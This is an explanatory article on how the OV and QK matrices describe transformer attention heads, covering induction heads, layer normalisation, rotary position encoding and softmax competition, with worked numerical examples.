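# How completely OV and QK circuits describe transformer attention

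## What are the OV and QK circuits of an attention head?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind language models such as GPT-3, and its attention heads are the parts that carry information from one position in a text to another. The OV and QK circuits are two matrices that describe what a single head does. The QK (query-key) matrix gives each pair of positions a score, and these scores determine where the head reads. The OV (output-value) matrix determines what the head writes after reading. Researchers can compute both matrices from the model's parameters, the numbers set by training, without running the model on any text.

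Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) set out this description in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They worked at the AI company Anthropic in mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to recover the computations inside a trained network, much as a programmer might recover source code from a compiled program. Their contribution was to use this algebra, which they did not present as new, to interpret small models from their parameters.

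### From tokens to logits

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 entries in the 2021 models). An embedding matrix W_E turns each token into a vector. This vector is the initial value of the residual stream, the running vector at each position to which every layer adds its output. Attention layers, made up of several heads working in parallel, move information between positions. MLP layers (small feed-forward networks) process each position separately. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix W_U converts the vector at each position into logits, one number for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

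Layers change the residual stream only by adding to it. A later layer therefore reads the sum of what the earlier layers wrote, and everything below relies on being able to multiply out that sum and look at each contribution separately.

The model has to predict each token from the ones before it, so a head at position i may read only from positions j ≤ i. The causal mask enforces this by removing all later positions before the softmax.

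### One head as two matrices

The usual description of an attention head uses four parameter matrices, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O. At every position, the head computes a query W_Q x_i, a key W_K x_i and a value W_V x_i from the residual stream vector x_i. The attention score for a pair of positions is the dot product of the query at one position (the query position) and the key at a position it can attend to (the key position). For each query, a softmax turns the scores into attention weights that sum to one. The head then computes the weighted sum of the value vectors, multiplies it by W_O and adds the result to the residual stream.

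Elhage and colleagues collapse these steps into two lines:

h(x)_i = Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j, summing over j ≤ i

A = softmax(x^T W_Q^T W_K x)

Here A_ij is the weight that query position i gives to key position j, and the table A is the head's attention pattern on that text. Implementations also divide each score by the square root of the head's dimension, which only rescales the scores by a constant. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) includes this factor in its formula.

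The four matrices now appear only in the products W_OV = W_O W_V and W_QK = W_Q^T W_K, so the head's behavior depends only on these products. For example, if R is any invertible matrix of the right size, replacing W_Q with R W_Q and W_K with (R^{-1})^T W_K changes the head's queries and keys but leaves every score the same, because R cancels in the product. A similar change to W_V and W_O leaves W_OV the same. An individual coordinate of a query, key or value therefore has no fixed meaning, although the two products do. In practice, models keep the four matrices separate, because multiplying by two thin matrices in turn is much faster than multiplying by their full product.

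The products are large but low-rank. In a typical model from the 2021 work, the residual stream has 768 dimensions and a head has 64. W_V maps 768 numbers to 64 and W_O maps them back to 768, so W_OV is a 768-by-768 matrix of rank at most 64. A head can therefore read at most 64 independent directions from a position and write to at most 64. Two heads can easily use separate parts of the stream and never interact. W_QK is limited in the same way, though the two ranks can differ. *Paying Attention to Facts* (2025) varies them separately in a toy one-layer model and finds that the model's capacity depends more on the OV dimension than on the QK dimension.

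In the head equation, W_OV acts on the vector at each key position separately, and only A mixes positions. Given the attention weights in A, the output is a linear function of the residual stream. The head computes attention scores with W_QK and converts them to weights with a softmax over every position the query can see, so each weight depends on all of those scores.

### Reading a one-layer model

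Elhage and colleagues started with toy models that have attention layers and no MLP layers. With one attention layer, the vector that a head reads at position j is just the embedding of the token there (leaving position information aside). Write t_j for that token as a vector with a single one in it, so that x_j = W_E t_j. Substituting this into the head equation and multiplying by the unembedding gives the logits at position i as a sum:

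logits at i = W_U W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij · W_U W_OV^h W_E t_j

The first term is the direct path from a token to the prediction after it, using no information from other positions. At best it can learn which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Each remaining term belongs to one head h and is described by two tables. The table W_E^T W_QK W_E gives the attention score for every pair of query and key tokens. The table W_U W_OV W_E gives how much attending fully to a given token raises or lowers the logit of every possible next token. Each table has a row and a column for every vocabulary entry, so it contains about 2.5 billion numbers.

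Together, the tables describe skip-trigrams, which consist of an earlier source token, the current token, and a next token whose probability changes. One that Elhage and colleagues found is "Israel … K" followed by "nes", as in Knesset, the Israeli parliament. Others reflect how the tokenizer splits text. The name "Ralph" is one token when a space comes before it, but splits into "R" and "alph" at the start of a paragraph. At the fragment "R", some heads attend to an earlier " Ralph" and raise the logit of "alph". *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) defines the same two tables for small models that have to choose the right name to finish a sentence.

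Even here, a table of token pairs has limits. It leaves out attention based on position, which a few heads mainly rely on, for instance to attend to the previous token. An entry near zero may only mean that another head already performs that function. The scores of different query tokens are also not on a common scale. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of the one-layer model to understanding a giant linear regression. They say no algorithmic mystery remains, but the model is too large to hold in mind.

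### Copying heads and predictable mistakes

A summary statistic helps with the size problem. Elhage and colleagues most wanted to detect copying, which takes up much of the capacity of most heads in their one-layer models. When a head copies, its OV table raises the logit of whatever token the head attends to, while its QK table directs attention towards tokens that could plausibly come next.

The test for copying uses eigenvalues. An eigenvector of a matrix M is a vector v that M only rescales, so Mv = λv, where λ is the eigenvalue. When M is the OV table, v is a weighted mixture of tokens, and a positive λ means that attending to this mixture raises the logits of the same mixture. For example, attending to plural words might make other plural words more likely. A random matrix should have as many positive as negative eigenvalues, along with many complex ones. In the 2021 one-layer model,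 10 of the 12 heads had eigenvalues positive enough to count as significantly copying, which agreed with inspection of the tables by hand. The calculation takes little compute because AB and BA have the same nonzero eigenvalues, so one can use a 64-by-64 matrix instead of the full table.

The test is good evidence of copying but not proof, because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower some token's own logit. For example, the matrix with rows (−1, −2) and (3, 4) has eigenvalues 1 and 2, but its first diagonal entry, the effect of the first token on its own logit, is −1. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal, so positive eigenvalues guarantee only that tokens raise their own logits on average. Elhage and colleagues kept the statistic because it agreed with the other measures they tried, including the diagonal itself.

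The two tables also explain a type of mistake. A skip-trigram involves a source token a, a current token b and a next token c, but no single table holds all three. The head's effect has the factored form f₁(a,b) · f₂(a,c), where the QK circuit supplies the first factor and the OV circuit supplies the second. Suppose one head makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely. Then "in" and "at" must both attend to "keep", and attention to "keep" must make both "mind" and "bay" more likely. The head therefore also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely.

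Suppose, for example, that the head attends from "in" to "keep" with a weight of 0.6 and from "at" to "keep" with a weight of 0.5, and that full attention to "keep" would add 2 to the logit of "mind" and 3 to that of "bay". The head then adds 1.2 to the logit of "mind" after "in" and 1.5 to that of "bay" after "at", but it adds 1.8 to that of "bay" after "in", more than it adds to either correct completion. The head cannot correct this alone, but other parts of the model can offset some of it, such as when the direct path lowers the logit of "bay" after "in".

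Elhage and colleagues report that such bugs are very common in the expanded tables, though they say they picked somewhat interesting examples to print. They did not measure how much the bugs worsen the model's predictions. The result is still a success for the method, which uses the parameters to explain an error that would look senseless from the model's behavior alone.

### Composition and the induction head

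In a model with two attention layers, the second-layer heads read a residual stream that already contains the output of the first-layer heads. An earlier head's output can feed a later head's queries, keys or values, which is called Q-composition, K-composition or V-composition respectively. Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends, while V-composition changes what it moves. V-composition behaves like an extra head, called a "virtual attention head", whose attention pattern is the product of the two heads' patterns and whose OV matrix is the product of their OV matrices.

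The best-known case of composition is the induction head, which continues a sequence that has occurred before. For example, a text might contain "the cat sat" and later repeat "the cat". In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from "sat" to the "cat" before it and writes information about "cat" into the residual stream at "sat". In the second layer, the induction head forms its query from the later "cat" and its key at "sat" from the information the first head wrote. The query and key match, so "sat" receives a high attention score. The induction head's OV circuit then copies "sat", raising its logit as the next token.

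This is K-composition, because the first head's output enters the second head's keys. A one-layer model has no way to do it, since there the key at "sat" can reflect only "sat" and its position. In the algebra, the score between positions i and j gains a term

t_i^T · W_E^T W_QK W_OV^prev W_E · t_k, with k = j − 1

in which W_QK belongs to the induction head and W_OV^prev to the previous-token head. The matrix in the middle compares the current token with the token before the key position. If it favours identical tokens, it too should have positive eigenvalues.

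Elhage and colleagues checked this in a two-layer model. The induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues both in this matching term and in their OV circuits. The sign was a real prediction, because a large composition score does not imply positive eigenvalues. This addresses their worry that the check was circular, since they had first noticed these heads for their large K-composition. They also ran the model on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where statistics about which word follows which are useless, and the heads still attended to the right places.

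To measure composition in that analysis, the team divided the size of the product of two heads' matrices by the sizes of the separate matrices. Because of a bug in their code, one diagram used the wrong values and showed K-composition with a single first-layer head and no other notable composition. The corrected values, published in 2023, still show the link to the previous-token head, but they also show two of the induction heads drawing on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The team also tested V-composition by ablating it, which means removing its contribution, for instance by setting its output to zero, and seeing how much worse the model predicts. V-composition mattered little in this model.

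Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, extended the study of induction heads to 34 models of up to 13 billion parameters. Interpreting the parameters is much harder in models with MLP layers, so they defined induction heads by behaviour. On a repeated random sequence, the head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence, and its output must raise the attended token's logit. Ablating such heads in small models greatly reduced in-context learning, which they defined as the improvement in prediction as a text gets longer. For large models, their evidence was mainly correlational.

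Induction heads can rely on different kinds of composition, so knowing that a head is an induction head is not enough to know what its QK circuit compares. Olsson and colleagues saw signs of Q-composition in GPT-2, an earlier language model from OpenAI. In this mechanism, a first head finds an earlier copy of the current token and copies its position, and a later head uses that position, shifted forward by one, in its query. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) finds both Q- and K-composition in masked diffusion models, which fill in blanks in a text instead of always predicting the next token. The token at a blank is hidden, so the query has to come from its neighbours.

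### From tokens to features

Describing the two tables in terms of tokens works well only when the vectors that enter a head are close to token embeddings. For deeper layers, researchers use features. A feature is a direction in the space of activations (the vectors a model computes as it runs) that represents one property of the text, such as being in French. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. The directions must then overlap, so reading one feature also picks up some of the others.

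A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network meant to undo this by rewriting an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. For an activation a, it computes coefficients z = σ(Ua + b), most of which are zero, and approximates a as Dz + c, where the columns of D are the dictionary directions. A transcoder has a similar sparse form, but *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) trains it to predict an MLP layer's output from that layer's input. In both cases, it remains open whether the learned directions are the ones the model uses. Shi and colleagues point to a test in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

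In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Chris Olah, who co-wrote the 2021 work, describes attention circuits in terms of features. X is a feature for some property of the current token, prev(X) is a feature for that property at the previous token, and say(X) is a feature that makes the model produce a token with that property. The OV circuit of a copying head turns X into say(X), while that of a previous-token head turns X into prev(X). An induction head's OV circuit also turns X into say(X), and its QK circuit matches X at the query with prev(X) at the key. Olah expects the QK circuit to match one step further back as well, so that a query preceded by Y matches a key that has Y two tokens before it.

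This also explains why the eigenvalue test worked. In a small model, the embeddings are roughly a list of the simplest features X, one for each token, and the unembeddings are the matching list of say(X). A head that sends each X to its own say(X) has a table with most of its weight on the diagonal, and such a table tends to have positive eigenvalues. The test was an indirect way to make a claim about features before anyone could extract them. Olah's matrices are sketches of what he expects, though, and Anthropic asks readers to treat the post like thoughts a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

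## Is the OV and QK description exact, and what does it assume?

A description of an attention head can be complete in three senses. It can be exact, giving the same output as the head on every input. It can be predictive, letting someone who has studied the OV and QK matrices tell what the head will do on a new text without running the model. And it can be small enough for a person to hold in mind. A description can be exact without being predictive or small. For example, a printout of all the model's parameters is exact, but nobody could use it to guess where a head will attend.

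Elhage and colleagues claim that the OV and QK description is exact, but they make this claim only for simplified models. Their equation for an attention head regroups the matrix products of ordinary attention, so it involves no approximation. They present the rest of their account as unfinished. Their tables are too large to take in, and they concede in a footnote that each attention weight depends on every token the query can attend to, so no single QK entry determines it.

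They also found no clearly right way to compare QK entries across query tokens, because the softmax gives the same weights when a constant is added to all of one query's scores. *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) lists this property among the exact symmetries of attention. For example, scores of 3, 1 and 0 give weights of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and so do scores of 103, 101 and 100. A large entry therefore means little except in comparison with the other entries for the same query token. One could subtract each query token's average score, but the result would depend on whether the average counts all 50,000 tokens equally or weights them by how often they occur.

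### Layer normalisation

Elhage and colleagues also left several parts of real transformers out of their equations. One is layer normalisation, which most models apply to each residual stream vector before passing it to a layer. It subtracts the average of the vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation σ, multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and adds a learned bias.

Subtracting the average and applying the gain are fixed linear operations, so researchers can fold them into W_Q, W_K and W_V. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (Li, 2026) did this for the QK matrices of seven models. In the models with learned position vectors, the scores recomputed from the folded matrices matched the models' own scores to within 0.0001.

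The division by σ can't be folded in, because σ is different for every vector. Leaving biases aside, the score becomes

s_ij = x_i^T W_QK x_j / (σ_i σ_j)

The query's σ_i divides all of its scores, so it controls how sharply the head focuses. For example, scores of 2 and 0 for two keys give weights of 0.88 and 0.12. Doubling σ_i makes the scores 1 and 0 and the weights 0.73 and 0.27. The key's σ_j differs from one key to the next, so it can also change which key scores higher. Each σ depends on the whole vector at its position, including directions that don't otherwise affect the head's scores. In a model with 768 dimensions and 64-dimensional heads, W_K maps at least 704 dimensions to zero, but anything an earlier layer writes there can still increase σ_j and shrink the score.

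Elhage and colleagues treat the division in the normalisation step as a variable reweighting of the terms in their sums, which makes it hard to compare terms that pass through different layers. This problem doesn't arise in the first attention layer of their models, where the vector is just a token's embedding and one can normalise each embedding once. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) split attention scores into contributions from features and recommend a linear approximation of the normalisation step instead.

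### Biases and MLP layers

Many models add learned bias vectors b_Q and b_K to the queries and keys. Elhage and colleagues leave them out because a model without biases can imitate them by keeping one coordinate of the residual stream fixed at one. Multiplying out the dot product shows what they do:

(W_Q x_i + b_Q)^T (W_K x_j + b_K) = x_i^T W_QK x_j + b_Q^T W_K x_j + x_i^T W_Q^T b_K + b_Q^T b_K

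The last two terms do not depend on the key position j, so they add the same constant to all of a query's scores and the softmax cancels them. The term b_Q^T W_K x_j, which W_QK does not contain, remains and raises some keys' scores relative to others regardless of the query. A bias on the values adds the same vector, W_O b_V, to the head's output at every position regardless of the attention pattern, because attention weights sum to one.

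MLP layers are a much larger omission. They hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and Elhage and colleagues expect that less than the remaining third can be understood without them, because many heads interact with MLP layers. In a one-layer model, the same algebra still gives a neuron's input as a sum like the one for the logits, with the neuron's input weights in place of W_U, so one can read off how much a token excites the neuron, either directly or through a head. The neuron then applies a nonlinear activation function, so the sum can't be multiplied out any further.

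In principle, even the obstacle posed by MLP layers can be removed. *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads* (2023) proves that an MLP layer with ℓ neurons is equivalent to ℓ attention heads of internal dimension 1, given an extra "bias token" and an unusual mask. This works because a softmax can reproduce an activation function. When there are only two positions, with scores s and 0, the softmax gives the first a weight of 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Multiplying this weight by a value of s gives SiLU, a common activation function.

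A whole transformer can be described exactly with OV and QK matrices, but the description needs an extra attention head for each MLP neuron. In a model with 768 dimensions and four times as many neurons per MLP layer, that adds 3,072 heads to the 12 already in each layer. The MLP's nonlinearity also remains, inside the softmaxes of the new heads, so the description is no easier to understand or predict from.

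### Rotary encoding gives one matrix per distance

A head also needs information about token positions. Elhage and colleagues' models add a position vector to the residual stream vector just before multiplying by W_Q and W_K, so a single W_QK still gives every score. ALiBi adds a distance-dependent number to each score. Rotary position encoding (RoPE), used in open model families such as Llama and Pythia, changes W_QK itself.

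RoPE splits the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and treats each pair as a point in a plane. It then rotates the point by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different speed in each plane. A dot product depends only on the difference between the angles, so the score depends on the distance d = i − j:

s_ij = x_i^T W_Q^T R_d W_K x_j

Here R_d is the matrix that rotates every plane by the angle for distance d, so each distance has its own QK matrix.

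For example, take a head with a single plane that turns 60° per token. Suppose that every token has the same query, (1, 0), and the same key, (0.5, 0.87), which lies 60° ahead of it. Without rotation, every score is 0.5. With rotation, the score is cos(60° × (d − 1)), which is highest at the previous token:

| Distance d | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from W_QK alone | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
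| Score with rotation | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Cosine part only | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 |

The last row comes from splitting the score into two parts, 0.5 cos(60°d) + 0.87 sin(60°d). The 0.5 is the ordinary dot product, which W_QK gives. The 0.87 measures how far the key is turned from the query, and W_QK alone does not determine it. Without the sine part, this head no longer scores the previous token higher than the current one.

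The same split works in general. A 64-dimensional head has 32 planes, each with one cosine matrix and one sine matrix, and these 64 matrices generate the whole family. W_QK is only the sum of the 32 cosine matrices, so two heads with the same W_QK can behave differently. Li made such pairs by shuffling the coordinates of W_Q and W_K in the same way, which leaves their product unchanged but assigns the coordinates to different planes and rotation speeds.

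The description is still exact if one keeps the whole family of tables, but it is much bigger. With a context of 2,048 tokens, each head in a one-layer model would need 2,048 tables of 2.5 billion entries each, or 64 tables and a rule for combining them.

### How heads use the rotation

How much this matters depends on which planes a head relies on, because they turn at very different speeds. In the usual setting for a 64-dimensional head, the fastest plane turns 57° per token. The slowest turns so little that the cosine of its rotation angle is still 0.99 at a distance of 1,000 tokens. A head that relies on slow planes can match content almost regardless of distance, so W_QK describes it well, while fast planes let a head pick out a position.

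*Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (2025) finds that positional heads rely on high frequencies and heads that match content rely on low ones. In a toy model with one head, restricting the available frequencies changed which kind of task the head could do. *AdaRoPE* (2026) reports that heads with fixed rotation speeds use only some of their planes, and that which planes they use depends on how far back they can attend.

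Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, found both kinds of behaviour in a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They split W_Q and W_K into small pieces and computed how strongly each query piece interacts with each key piece at each distance. Some pairs interact about equally strongly at every distance, while others vary a lot. One pair is strongest at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones, and removing its query piece greatly reduces attention to recent tokens in several heads.

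Li tested the sine part by removing it from one head at a time in three models with RoPE and measuring the loss (prediction error) on a task that requires induction. In each model, the largest increase came from one of the two strongest previous-token heads. The loss rose from 0.52 to 2.24 in Pythia-410m, from 0.56 to 1.11 in Pythia-1.4B and from 0.30 to 0.91 in Llama-3-8B, while removing the sine part from 92–99% of heads had almost no effect. Li says the removal eliminates induction, which seems too strong, since guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens would give a loss of about 10.8. But these heads clearly depend on the sine part, which W_QK leaves out.

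The position scheme also affects W_QK. In the example above, W_QK would be a 60° rotation if W_Q were the identity, and a rotation has complex eigenvalues. Li scored every head by how much of its eigenvalues' total size is imaginary. The five strongest previous-token heads had a median rank between the 79th and 89th percentile in each of the three RoPE models, but between the 14th and 26th in the four others. The two groups don't overlap, although with only seven models the p-value could not have been lower than 0.029. Someone who reads eigenvalues without knowing the position scheme could easily misjudge a head.

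A model can learn induction without the sine part. Li also trained small two-layer models while penalising the sine part until it vanished. These models took about 1.4 times as long to learn induction, but their previous-token heads still peaked one token back. A score made only of cosines can't distinguish one token back from one token ahead, but the causal mask removes the token ahead.

### What W_Q and W_K leave open

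Without RoPE, any invertible matrix inserted between W_Q and W_K cancels, which leaves 4,096 numbers free in a 64-dimensional head. With RoPE, the inserted matrix cancels only if it commutes with every rotation R_d. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) shows that this condition leaves one rotation and one scaling per plane, or 64 free numbers. The other 4,032 now affect the scores, so W_QK alone no longer determines them.

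*GaugeQuant* (2026) counts only the rotations, which gives 32 angles for such a head, and considers them too few to be useful for compressing a model. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) covers grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key matrix. These heads must also share the remaining freedom, because any change to the shared keys affects all of them. RoPE does not rotate the values, so it leaves the freedom between W_V and W_O unchanged.

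The remaining freedom still makes some common measurements unreliable. Yao and colleagues point out that the angle between two keys is not a property of what the model computes, because stretching the keys in one plane and shrinking the queries in the same plane changes the angle without changing any attention score. Gradients are also affected, since doubling W_Q and halving W_K halves the gradient for W_Q and doubles the gradient for W_K. According to *Same Function, Different Gradients*, a ranking of heads by gradient size may therefore change even though the model's outputs do not.

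### Normalised queries and capped scores

Some newer architectures also change the queries and keys before computing the scores. Qwen3, an open model family from Alibaba, normalises each query and key to a standard length and applies learned gains before taking their dot product. The length of a key depends on W_K^T W_K, which W_QK does not determine, so W_QK alone is not enough to compute the scores, even without RoPE. The scores are also no longer proportional to their inputs, since doubling the vector from which a key is computed leaves the normalised key unchanged (if there is no bias).

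Google's Gemma 2 caps its scores instead, replacing each score s with 50 tanh(s/50). A score of 10 only drops to 9.9, but if two features each contribute 50 to a score, the total drops from 100 to 48.2. The cap keeps scores in the same order, and one can still calculate the capped score exactly from the uncapped one. But adding a constant to all of a query's scores now changes the attention weights, so bias terms that an ordinary softmax cancels can affect them.

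### Counting the paths

In deeper models, composition adds a problem of scale, even without any of these complications. Take an attention-only model with 12 heads per layer. A head in the second layer reads a sum of 13 vectors, namely the token's embedding and the outputs of the 12 first-layer heads. Its score multiplies such a sum at the query position by another at the key position, so it expands into 13 × 13 = 169 terms:

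- 1 term compares the two tokens' embeddings directly.
- 12 terms are pure Q-composition, with an earlier head's output only on the query side.
- 12 terms are pure K-composition, with an earlier head's output only on the key side. The matching term of an induction head is one of these.
- 144 terms have an earlier head's output on both sides.

Each term contains a matrix computable from the parameters, but every term except the direct one also contains the attention patterns of first-layer heads, which depend on the text. Unlike a first-layer head, a second-layer head therefore has no fixed table of token-pair scores that can be computed from the parameters alone.

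The number of terms grows exponentially with depth. In a 12-layer version of this model, a path to the last layer can pass through one of 12 heads or skip them all at each of the 11 earlier layers. That gives 13^11, or about 1.8 × 10^12, paths on the query side and as many on the key side. The expansion of one last-layer head's score is still exact, but it has about 3.2 × 10^24 terms, too many to list.

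A few terms may make up most of the sum. Li compared the QK matrix of each of three induction heads in GPT-2 small with the OV matrices of all 60 or 72 heads in earlier layers. The same previous-token head ranked first every time. This is encouraging for finding known circuits, but it doesn't show that the lower-ranked terms are small when added together.

Elhage and colleagues measured such totals for the OV side without listing the paths. They run the model once and save its attention patterns, which they hold fixed in all later runs. In the second run, they save each head's output without adding it to the residual stream, so only the direct path from token to logits contributes. In each later run, they add the head outputs saved in the previous run, which includes paths through one more head. The change in loss between successive runs gives the joint effect of all paths through a given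 number of heads. For a 12-layer model, this takes 14 runs, including the one that saves the patterns, instead of computing trillions of terms. With this method, they found that V-composition mattered little in their two-layer model, though they suspected that it matters more in larger ones.

Kamath and colleagues ran into the same growth when they tried to work out which heads connect two features several layers apart. They avoid it by describing the residual stream in terms of features again at every layer, so that each connection passes through only one attention layer. This makes the count manageable, but the features never add up exactly to the residual stream vector, so each layer leaves an unexplained error term.

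## What does softmax make depend on every earlier token?

Depth makes a head's scores hard to list, but softmax makes its attention weights hard to predict even in a one-layer model, where the QK table holds a fixed score for every pair of tokens. Take one query and write s_j for its score with the key at position j. The attention weight on that position is

A_j = e^(s_j) / Z, where Z = Σ_m e^(s_m), summing over every position m that the query can see

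Z is the softmax denominator. It cancels in the ratio of two weights:

A_j / A_k = e^(s_j − s_k)

The ratio of two attention weights depends only on the query and the two keys. Each weight also depends on the softmax denominator Z, and therefore on every visible token. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) states as a theorem that differences between scores fully determine the attention pattern. The QK circuit determines each of these differences, but computing a weight from a single difference also requires knowing the other visible tokens.

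For example, suppose a head helps to predict which language people speak in a Canadian city. The query is "speaks". The text contains "Vancouver", which scores 3, and four filler tokens (counting "speaks" itself), which score 0. Since e^3 is 20.1 and e^0 is 1, "Vancouver" gets a weight of 20.1/24.1 = 0.83. Now add "Montreal", which scores 4, to the text. Since e^4 is 54.6, the weight of "Vancouver" falls to 20.1/78.7 = 0.26, while "Montreal" gets 0.69. "Vancouver" has lost more than two-thirds of its weight, even though its table entry is still 3 and it still gets 20.1 times as much attention as each filler.

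Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Read Everything*, write the weight in logarithms, as log A_j = s_j − log Z. The denominator Z shifts every log-weight by the same amount, so it never changes which position ranks first, but it also fixes the sum of the weights, so raising one position's score lowers the weights of the others. Lee (2026), in *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention*, instead subtracts from each score the average over all the positions the query can see. The centred scores add up to zero and still determine every weight. In the example, the centred score of "Vancouver" is 2.4 without "Montreal" and 1.8 with it. Centring puts different queries on a common scale, which Elhage and colleagues had no clear way to do for their tables, but it can be done only for a given text, because the average depends on which tokens are there.

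### Suppression without a negative entry

Competition between positions also affects how to read the OV table. Suppose full attention to "Vancouver" adds 1 to the logit of "English", full attention to "Montreal" subtracts 1, and the fillers have no effect. The head's effect on this logit is the average of these effects, weighted by attention. Without "Montreal", it is +0.83. With "Montreal", the weights on "Vancouver" and "Montreal" are about 0.26 and 0.69, and the effect is −0.44 (calculated before rounding the weights).

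"Montreal" would suppress "English" even if it wrote nothing. Its OV entry for "English" would then be zero, but it would still take most of the attention from "Vancouver", and the output would fall to +0.26. A token can even suppress an output that its own entry promotes:

| Text before the prediction | Weight on "Vancouver" | Effect on "English" |
|---|---|---|
| "Vancouver" and 4 fillers | 0.83 | +0.83 |
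| The same with "Montreal", OV entry −1 | 0.26 | −0.44 |
| The same with "Montreal", OV entry 0 | 0.26 | +0.26 |
| The same with "Montreal", OV entry +0.5 | 0.26 | +0.60 |
| "Vancouver" and 400 fillers | 0.05 | +0.05 |

One formula covers all the rows with "Montreal". If a new token takes a weight a, every other weight is multiplied by 1 − a, so an old output o becomes (1 − a)o + av, where v is the new token's own effect. The output falls whenever v is less than o, so the sign of an OV entry alone doesn't determine whether adding a token will raise or lower an output.

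The same holds for small changes to a score. Raising s_j increases both the numerator of A_j and the denominator, so A_j changes at the rate A_j − A_j² = A_j(1 − A_j). For any other position k, only the denominator changes, so A_k changes at the rate −A_k A_j. In one formula,

∂A_k/∂s_j = A_k (1[j = k] − A_j)

where 1[j = k] is 1 if j and k are the same position and 0 otherwise. Added up over all k, these changes come to zero, because the weights always sum to one. The effect of a score also depends on how much attention the position already has. Raising the score of "Vancouver" increases its weight at a rate of 0.14 per unit when the weight is 0.83, but at a rate of only 0.01 when it is 0.99.

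Multiplying each change by the effect v_k at that position and adding up gives the change in the output:

∂o/∂s_j = A_j (v_j − o)

Raising a position's score moves the output towards that position's effect. The size of this shift depends on the current output, o, which depends on every other token. Any method for explaining attention weights one token at a time has to divide up this shared effect.

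The simplest form of linear attention, an alternative to softmax that needs less compute, removes the competition between tokens by leaving out both the exponential and the denominator. Each position contributes its score times its effect, whatever else is in the text. "Vancouver" would always contribute +3, and adding a "Montreal" that writes nothing would not affect the result. You could then predict each contribution from a pair of tokens alone. But Le and colleagues report that linear-attention models still do worse than softmax models at retrieving one item from a long context, partly because contributions from many irrelevant tokens add up.

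### Parts of a score that cancel

Not every part of a score affects the attention pattern. A bias term that is the same for every key cancels in the softmax, while one that depends only on the key remains and makes some positions attract attention whatever the query is. A head without biases has such terms too, because residual stream vectors usually have a nonzero average. Write each vector as that average x̄ plus a remainder δ. The score becomes

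s_ij = δ_i^T W_QK δ_j + x̄^T W_QK δ_j + δ_i^T W_QK x̄ + x̄^T W_QK x̄

The last two terms are the same for every key, so they cancel even if they are large. A researcher who ranks the contributions to a score by size could therefore pick one that has no influence on where the head attends. The second term, which depends only on the key, remains. Lee's plots of one head in LLaMA-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, show the effect of key-only terms. Some positions score high or low for all queries, which appears as vertical stripes in the table of centred scores.

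*Multi-Head Attention* (2020) concludes that a model can do without the bias on the keys because it appears only in terms that cancel. Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023), in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*, tested this by replacing biases in trained models with random numbers between −5 and 5. In RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model, random key biases left accuracy on a sentiment task at 96.4%. Random query biases, which produce terms that depend only on the key, reduced it to 70.1%. When they trained GPT-2 small from scratch, the average test loss was 2.925 both with and without key biases.

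The result does not hold with rotary encoding, which none of their models uses. With rotary encoding, the key bias contributes x_i^T W_Q^T R_d b_K, which depends on the distance d between the two positions, so it differs between keys. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) describes key biases as irrelevant in any softmax-based head, which is too general if the model adds them before the rotation.

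### Longer texts dilute attention

The last row of the table shows that a head can lose its focus without any strong competitor. With 400 fillers instead of four, "Vancouver" gets only 20.1/420.1 = 0.05 of the attention. To get back to 0.83, its score would have to rise by log 100 (the natural logarithm), from 3 to 7.6. In general, a token that outscores each of n − 1 others by Δ gets at least a weight c only if

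Δ ≥ log(n − 1) + log(c/(1 − c))

*Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves the corresponding result for a group of relevant tokens. If the score gap stays fixed, the weight on each relevant token falls in proportion to 1/n as the text length n grows.

Attention scores in real models cannot grow without limit. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) points out that the scores are bounded if the vectors entering a head and the matrix W_QK are both bounded. For example, if all scores lie between −5 and 5, one token can get at most e^10 (about 22,000) times as much attention as another, so in a text of a million tokens, no token can get more than about 2% of the attention.

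Dilution can leave the prediction unchanged. If the fillers write nothing, the head's output gets smaller but keeps its direction, and a later normalisation step may scale it up again. The flip-flop paper makes this argument for its task, in which a model has to recall the last bit it stored. Dilution does more harm when many of the other tokens also write something.

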